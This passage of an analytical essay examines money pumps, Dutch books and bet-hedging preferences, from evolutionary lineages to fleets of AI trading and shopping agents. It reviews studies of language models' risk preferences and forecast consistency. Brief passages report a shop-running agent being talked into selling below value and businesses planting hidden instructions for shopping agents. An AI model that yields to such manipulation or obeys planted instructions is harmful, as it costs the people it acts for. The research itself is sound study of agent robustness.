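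Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, derive the same pattern in a more general form. In their model, an individual's fitness is (1 − w) + w × (the reward from a lottery), where w measures how much the lottery matters to total fitness. Selection favours the lottery with the higher geometric mean when w is near 1, and the one with the higher ordinary average when w is near 0. For a choice between A and a sure 2.25, their formula favours the sure payoff when w is above 0.32 and A when w is lower.

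This protects only a copy that counts its other income. An agent that judges each offer in isolation behaves as if N were 0, however rich it is. Fan and colleagues think that in people, w has become the amount of attention a risk receives, and they use this to explain choices like those Allais described. Most people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Yet most also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. For someone with $14,000, the first choice requires w to be above 0.843 and the second requires it to be below. No fixed w produces both, so the explanation assumes that attention is lower in the second question than in the first. If so, a trader could charge more to remove a small risk by making the risk look important.

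The protection also weakens if stakes grow with income. A lineage with N = 100 whose acts all yield a hundred times as much (250 for S, and 400 or 100 for A) would pay up to about 8 for the first trade and 34 for the second. These are 2.3% and 9.6% of its average total, the same shares that a lineage with N = 1 would pay with the original acts, so being richer doesn't protect it.

Small bets can add up to a large stake when they depend on the same condition. Suppose the lineage with N = 100 makes a hundred separate choices at the original scale, all depending on the same weather. The risks add up to the large stake just described, and replacing S with A in every choice is still worth about 8. If each choice depended on a different shared condition, independent of the others, making all the replacements would be worth only about 0.08.

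### Repetition and learning

A small limit on each fee doesn't limit the total. In the re-toss pump, a naive copy pays repeatedly for the same coin toss between A and B. Each re-toss at the highest fee it will accept reduces M to √(M² − 2.25). Starting from N = 100, about 3,500 re-tosses would take half of what the lineage has. Because fees rise as the lineage gets poorer, about 1,170 more would take nearly all the rest. A sophisticated copy still buys only one re-toss.

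Trading costs can stop this early. The first re-toss earns at most 0.011 per copy, so a trader who spends 0.02 on each transaction won't start. In an early version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only against agents who, like the naive copy, are wrong about their own future behaviour.

The re-toss pump is easy to notice, since a copy that remembers its last few trades can see that it has paid several fees and still has a toss between A and B. Selling private gambles too cheaply is harder to notice, because the copy may never find out what the gamble paid or how the others fared.

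Evidence suggests that people can be slow to learn about themselves even when records are available. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, describes a 2011 study by Nardotto of people who had chosen an overly expensive gym membership over paying per visit. These members overestimated both how often they would go and how often they had gone, and experience did little to improve their choices.

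### Competition among traders

The trader in all these examples has no competitors. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive market, nobody makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, even if her preferences change over time and she doesn't expect them to.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example of someone with 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Each day, she gives every later day half the weight of the present one. She wrongly believes that tomorrow she will weigh the last two days equally.

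| | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

She ends up with less on all three days if she deals with a single trader, but if traders compete, she makes the same kind of trades and gets back exactly what she had. Competition forces traders to offer a common price, and swapping goods at a common price can't reduce the total value of what she holds.

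Selden and Wei (2015) explain in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* that the theorem requires that people know current and future prices, that those prices don't change, and that the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for each day. To show why the last condition is needed, they give Laibson and Yariv's own counterexample. On the first day, someone cares only about the third day, but she knows that on the second day she will care about the second day as well. The richer she is on the second day, the less she will leave for the third, so her best move on the first day is to throw away some of her wealth.

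A bet-hedger doesn't fully meet the last condition either, because the value of an act after heads depends on what other copies do after tails. But the argument about prices still applies to a naive copy. Traders who don't mind weather risk value A and S equally, at 2.5, so competition drives both fees in the two-trade pump to almost nothing. The copy swaps S for A, gets heads, swaps back, and ends up with its original plan.

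Competition also undermines the pump in which a sophisticated copy pays a trader not to offer S after heads. When there are many traders, paying one of them is useless because another will make the offer. The copy therefore doesn't pay, but it can't stick to its plan either, and the lineage's growth factor falls from 2.5 to 2.385. Laibson gives a similar example. A sophisticated person who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units trades at fair prices to 3, 2 and 1, and is worse off by the standards of all three days. She could avoid this by buying a binding commitment, but only if no third party can undo it.

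False beliefs are a separate problem. In Laibson's illustration, someone who thinks that any apple will save her life still pays the ordinary price, because every shop sells apples. If she thinks only one farm's apples will work, that farm can charge her far more. Similarly, a copy that overvalues private coins pays the ordinary price as long as many honest sellers can make them, but it can be overcharged if it trusts only one seller. Competition also reduces profit margins slowly when buyers misjudge what sellers offer. Laibson calculates that if their errors follow a normal distribution, going from 10 sellers to a million cuts the margin by only about two thirds.

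Heidhues and colleagues identify another limit. Competition should make firms return the profits from hidden fees to customers by lowering advertised prices. But if the advertised price is too low, people who don't want the product will take the offer and avoid the fees. Firms therefore stop cutting the price before that point and keep the remaining profits. Similarly, a trader who expected to collect 0.4 from each naive copy after heads could afford to pay copies to take A, but would be reluctant to do so if many were likely to keep the payment and refuse the second trade.

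### Selection against exploitable variants

Laibson notes that economists who use Dutch books against unusual preferences argue either that such trades would bankrupt anyone with those preferences, or that the preferences must be rare because we rarely see such trades. Laibson and Yariv's theorem weakens both arguments in competitive markets, because people with unusual preferences can survive there without anyone pumping them for money.

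The bankruptcy argument works better for a lineage that faces a trader without rivals. Suppose a trader appears in one year out of ten and runs the two-trade pump at fees of 0.1 and 0.4, and the copies have no other income. In those years, a variant that accepts both trades has a growth factor of 2.07 instead of 2.385. After a century, it is about a quarter the size of a variant that refuses them. If traders were present while selection shaped the policy, the surviving variants probably refuse the trades.

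Selection removes a weakness only as fast as the weakness reduces the number of offspring, so other income slows the process. At N = 100, even a trader who came every year and charged the highest acceptable fees would need more than 8,000 years to halve the exploitable variant's size relative to the other variant's. The copies best protected by their income are therefore also the most likely to keep the disposition, which makes them vulnerable if their stakes later grow.

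If traders appear only after selection has finished, selection won't have filtered out the disposition to judge afresh, so it may still be common. Refusing every late offer might even have been a disadvantage if the only traders around were honest and had something useful to sell. By the time a dishonest trader arrives, the whole lineage may share the weakness, and selection can't favour a safer variant until one arises.

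## How exploitable a real AI agent would be

The money pumps described so far work only on an agent that has bet-hedging preferences. Standard AI training gives an agent little reason to develop such preferences.

### What training rewards

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives numerical rewards for its actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that the usual goal is to maximize expected total reward, which is the average over infinitely many separate runs of the same policy.

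An average adds results instead of multiplying them, so a bad run lowers the total but doesn't reduce what the next run can earn. An agent trained this way has no reason to prefer any of A, B and S, since all three average 2.5, or to pay for a private coin. It would choose A over a sure 2.4. This holds even if all the copies in one round of training face the same weather, as long as there are many rounds, because the results are still added across wet and dry rounds.

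Compounding within a single run doesn't change the goal. Baumann and colleagues describe a game where an agent starts with 100 units and repeatedly stakes a fraction of its wealth on a fair coin. A win adds 50% of the stake and a loss takes away 40%. Staking everything gives the highest average wealth, which grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss leave the agent with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it had, so a typical agent's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. Its wealth would grow fastest, by about 0.6% a round, if it staked a quarter each time. When researchers trained agents on this game with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, the agents did better than if they had always staked everything, but still ended with less than they started with.

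Developers can train agents for growth directly, using the method in *Beyond expected value* (2025), which adds the long-run growth rate to the training goal with an adjustable weight. But rewarding growth in each agent's own wealth produces ordinary caution. An agent that maximises the average logarithm of its own payoff values a private coin toss between A and B at 2, the same as either act alone. It is an expected utility maximiser, so money pumps that exploit violations of Independence don't work on it. To make an agent value the private coin toss at 2.5, a developer would have to reward it for the logarithm of the whole fleet's average payoff.

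### When success compounds across copies

Bet-hedging could also arise after training, from how a company decides which agents to keep. Suppose a company runs trading agents under several policies and lets the agents reinvest their profits. Capital then grows as offspring do in evolution. If all the agents with one policy face the same market risk, their capital rises and falls together, and the agents whose policy has the highest growth rate eventually hold most of the money. If the company instead withdraws the profits every year and gives each policy the same starting capital, the policy with the highest average return earns the most.

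A company might also judge whole fleets by their joint results. If it drops any fleet that averages less than 2 in any year, a fleet that always does A will disappear in the first dry year, while fleets that do S, toss private coins or get a sure 2.1 will survive. Such a rule rewards staying above the threshold and can favour more caution than the growth criterion does.

Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated selection among agents whose shared environment switched at random between good and harsh conditions. One type of agent multiplied quickly in good conditions and died quickly in harsh ones, while the other did both slowly. Each agent inherited a probability of producing offspring of the fast type. Average growth was highest when this probability was about 80%, but the risk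 of extinction was lowest when it was near zero. In populations of at most 100, the probability evolved to a level between these values. In larger populations, it came close to the value that maximised growth. If AI fleets behave similarly, small ones may become more cautious than the growth criterion predicts.

*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013) describes an older simulation in which small populations also evolved caution about private risk. Each agent took one gamble in its lifetime, with its own separate draw. Agents inherited their probability of winning, and rarer prizes were proportionately larger, so every gamble had the same average payoff. Selection should therefore be neutral in a large population, and it was close to neutral with thousands of agents. In populations of 100, the average probability of winning evolved to 0.69, compared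 with the 0.5 expected without selection. Caution also evolved among 16,384 agents when they lived in groups of 128. It evolved only when the gamble was rare and had a large effect on the number of offspring.

These results support the link between compounding and caution, but the agents in both simulations were simple programs with one inherited probability. Neither simulation included a trader, so the results don't show whether selection would also produce agents that refuse a money pump.

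### Tests of language models' preferences

Language models can still have attitudes to risk that nobody intended. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with different expected returns and standard deviations. Each model had to answer with a single token (a unit of text such as "A"), so it couldn't reason first. All twelve were risk-averse, and the most cautious penalised risk nearly four times as heavily as the least cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) found two models more risk-averse than the study's human participants.

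Cyclic preferences expose an agent to a money pump, but risk aversion doesn't. On Buchanan and Foster's measure of transitivity, where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.857 and 1. They also never preferred a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk. The models did worst when Buchanan and Foster added a third option that was clearly worse than one of the first two. This often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original options to the other, which violates what economists call "independence of irrelevant alternatives". That condition is different from the Independence axiom.

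In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the Independence axiom directly. For example, they compared a model's choice between $30 and $20 with its choice after mixing a 33% chance of $10 into both options. Overall, models that reasoned before answering followed the axioms of expected utility more closely. But the prompts for Independence told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so consistent answers may show only that a model can follow this instruction. Without such instructions, the reasoning models still tended to maximise their average monetary gain, which suggests that they would pay nothing to hedge.

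One of these models, Qwen3-4B, usually preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This could make it vulnerable to Elga and Gustafsson's pump, in which agents pay to avoid information, but only if it would also prefer known odds when betting against the same events. Otherwise, it may expect the unknown chance of winning to be below 50%.

Other evidence for violations of expected utility theory is hard to interpret. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, its best-known rival in psychology, accurately described how the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct ranked gambles with three outcomes, but we can't tell from the poor fit which axiom the model violated.

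Randomness in a model's answers can also look like a violation of Independence. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) shows that a common test for Allais-style reversals is biased against expected utility when choices are random. Suppose a model prefers a sure prize to a gamble and picks it 90% of the time. If the experimenter cuts the chance of winning to a quarter in both options, less is at stake, so the model may pick the safer one only 63% of the time. It will then show the Allais reversal in about a third of trials and the opposite reversal in about 6%, even though its underlying preferences satisfy Independence.

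None of these tests separates shared from private risk, and none runs a complete money pump. Some methods rule out the distinction from the start. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), for instance, estimates a model's utility function from the contracts it accepts, on the assumption that only its own profit matters. A better experiment would run many copies of a model, tell them how their results combine, and ask what they would pay for each of four changes:

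| Agent | A sure 2.5 instead of a private gamble on 4 or 1 | S instead of A, for every copy | Private coins instead of a shared coin between A and B | S instead of A after heads, while half the copies do B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its average payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has logarithmic utility for its own payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hedges and judges afresh | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hedges and keeps its plan | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

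Only a bet-hedger pays for private coins. If it also pays to replace A after heads, the two-trade pump should work on it.

### Dutch books against forecasts

Researchers have done more to measure whether models' stated probabilities are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on how a trader could profit from inconsistent forecasts. Models that were more consistent by this measure also tended to make more accurate forecasts.

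A trader can make a Dutch book as profitable as they like by multiplying every stake. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) instead compares models by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked 14 overlapping questions, each in a separate session.

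In one especially inconsistent case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167. A trader could buy a $1 ticket on each separate range for about 78 cents in total and sell a $1 ticket on the combined range for about 82 cents. The trader would gain 3.3 cents whatever the return, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

Across the models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. These profits are hypothetical because nobody traded with the models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more consistent than much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

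Such Dutch books reveal inconsistent probabilities, which a bet-hedger need not have. A model could pass all these checks and still buy A before a coin toss and sell it back afterwards. It could also fail them without preferring to hedge.

### Agents that lost money to customers and sellers

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, managing the stock and setting the prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the agent lost money in the first phase of the experiment, Project Vend, and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

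Selling a cube far below cost is a sure loss, since the shop could have kept the cube for free. But the buyers caused this loss by persuading the agent to accept a single bad price, so they didn't need two offers that it ranked inconsistently. Anthropic later suggested that the agent had struggled because it lacked the right tools, and the company added a customer record system, among other things. The shop became profitable in the second phase, but Anthropic had also switched to newer models, so we can't tell how much the tools helped. According to The Decoder, the agent was still open to manipulation, and agents without strict guidelines are often too friendly to do business well.

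A trader who can change an agent's attitude to risk may be able to exploit it without finding a flaw in its preferences. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to express fear, it refused nearly every gamble, including ones that were favourable on average. A buyer who made an agent respond this way could buy a gamble from it cheaply, just as they could from a copy that wrongly believes its risk is shared.

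*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger market in Microsoft's simulation of the same name, where agents shopping for customers deal with agents representing businesses. A customer benefits only if the order includes everything they asked for, and benefits more the less they pay. When the software gave each shopping agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves.

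Customers' total benefit also fell when the agents received 100 search results instead of three, by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents tended to take the first proposal they received, so responding quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Bansal and colleagues also had businesses try fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to the shopping agents, and they report vulnerabilities across models.

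Poor search and a habit of accepting early offers explain much of the lost benefit. Customers' payoffs didn't depend on any shared gamble, so there was nothing to hedge. In both trials, a counterparty had easier ways to make money than a money pump that exploits violations of Independence.

### A customer who can ask again

An agent that randomises can be exploited in another simple way. Suppose a company's AI support agents settle complaints with either a replacement product or store credit. A replacement is better for the company if its supplier's prices fall, and credit is better if they rise, so the company hedges by having each agent toss a private coin to choose between them. Customers always prefer a replacement.

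Each conversation starts with a new copy that knows nothing about earlier ones, so a customer who gets credit can close the conversation and ask again. The chance of getting at least one offer of a replacement in k tries is 1 − (½)^k:

| Tries | Chance of a replacement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 93.75% |
| 5 | 96.9% |

Within five tries, the customer succeeds about 97% of the time. Each copy follows the 50:50 policy correctly, but the customer can keep trying until one gives the result they want.

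Suppose a replacement has the payoffs of A and store credit has those of B, with falling prices in place of wet years. If every customer asks up to five times, the company makes replacements in 97% of cases and its growth factor falls from 2.5 to 2.07, which removes nearly all the benefit of hedging. If only one customer in five keeps asking, it makes replacements in about 59% of cases and its growth factor is still 2.48. Neither scenario is a sure loss, because the company does better than planned when prices fall.

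To prevent this, the company can make one random draw for each order, store it with the order, and have every copy look it up. The customer then gets the same answer however often they ask, and half of all orders still get each result. A separate draw for each conversation would bring back the problem. Different orders still need separate draws, because using one draw for all of a day's orders would replace the company's private coins with a shared one.

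The company should use an external random number generator rather than rely on the model to choose at random. Andrews and Sarkar put each of their questions to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95% of its forecasts were identical every time, even though they had set it to vary its answers. Buchanan and Foster found that most of the open models they tested favoured whichever of two identical portfolios was listed first. Copies with the same prompt might therefore all break a tie between A and B in the same way.

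### Plans, records and claims about correlation

A stored draw is one example of a lasting plan. An agent could also record that it bought A to balance the copies doing B, and check that record before accepting a later swap. But recording a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. *KellyBench* (2026) tested models on a long series of bets. Most discussed Kelly staking, which sets stakes to make wealth grow as fast as possible, but many then used flat or improvised stakes. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for choosing stakes but never managed to use it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one football match. A plan protects an agent more reliably if the software that makes the trades enforces it.

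When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one session, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. But users normally ask in separate sessions, and a middleman could trade between the copies that answer them. A shared record of recent quotes might make the copies' prices more consistent, though Andrews and Sarkar did not test this.

Adding a summary of how often past returns fell in each range made the forecasts more consistent, but they became less consistent with the addition of the company's name, a news headline, or an irrelevant remark from the user, such as that their phone battery was at 70%. Records for a bet-hedging fleet should therefore be short and focus on what the fleet already holds and which offers other copies are considering.

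A company that runs many copies of an agent can check claims about how correlated their risks are by comparing the copies' results. Rare shocks are much harder to detect this way. A shared disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in ten years, so ten years of records could make the copies' risks look independent when they aren't.

Copies of one model may also share more risks than their designers expect. A misleading sales pitch that persuades one copy will probably persuade many others with the same model and prompt. A trader who finds such a pitch can therefore exploit many copies at once, even though each copy's mistakes might look like bad luck specific to that copy.

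### Whether exploitation makes agents coherent

Some people in AI safety argue that agents will lose bet-hedging preferences that violate Independence as they become more capable. They reason that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, and that a sufficiently advanced agent won't let itself be exploited, so it will end up maximising expected utility.

Thornley disputes this in *There are no coherence theorems*. He denies that any theorem establishes the first step, and he describes an agent that avoids losses without satisfying the axioms. Suppose an agent has no preference between two jobs, even after a small change in either salary. It might swap the first job for the second, then swap the second for the first at a lower salary, giving up money for nothing. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.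 The agent never has to act against its preferences to follow this rule, because it has no preference between the second job and the first at a lower salary. It can therefore avoid the loss without deciding which job is better.

Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume that the agent can compare any two options. A bet-hedger meets this assumption, since the growth criterion can compare any two policies, so the point doesn't help it. It could still adopt Thornley's rule and apply it to whole plans. When it buys A in the two-trade pump, it turns down the plan "heads: S, tails: B", worth 2.385. Selling A back after heads would complete a plan worth only 2.07, so the rule forbids the sale. The rule also forbids paying to toss again, because that plan is worth less than the free toss the agent already had.

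The rule even protects the agent from the trader who charges 0.1 not to offer S after heads. If the agent refuses to pay, it turns down a plan worth 2.4. Switching to S later would leave it with a plan worth only 2.385, so the rule requires it to keep A, and it gets the full 2.5 without paying. But an agent that judges afresh prefers S after heads, so following the rule then means acting against its current preference. Thornley's agent avoids this problem because it has no preference where the rule applies. A bet-hedger that follows the rule is choosing resolutely, and is open to Gustafsson's objections unless other copies give it a reason to keep A.

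The rule shows that pressure to avoid losses needn't produce expected utility preferences. An agent can instead change how it handles a series of offers, and an observer who sees that it never loses to a money pump can't tell whether it has done this or adopted expected utility preferences.

Developers could still train agents towards expected utility directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties that are zero exactly when a model's choices fit a given standard of rationality, including expected utility. Such a penalty works even if nobody exploits the model. The result would depend on what the developer counts as an outcome. If the penalty is based on each copy's own payoff, training will tend to remove a preference for private coins, but a penalty based on the growth of the whole fleet would allow that preference.

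Training against exploiters may also remove only the weaknesses they can find. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models against bettors of limited ability. It predicts that a model will become consistent on new questions of the kinds those bettors can exploit, but not on more complex ones. Traders in a real market would be similarly limited, because they also have to cover their costs. Exploiting the inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts would earn 0.2 cents per dollar staked, so a trader who paid half a cent per dollar in fees would lose money.

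The strongest evidence that agents are moving towards expected utility comes from studies of reasoning and forecasting, and has little to do with exploitation. Tak and colleagues' models became more consistent when they reasoned before answering, and Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the consistency of forecasts and their accuracy. Agents may therefore become more coherent as they get better at their ordinary work. But a fleet whose capital compounded under shared risk would still prefer private coins unless it could forecast the weather well.
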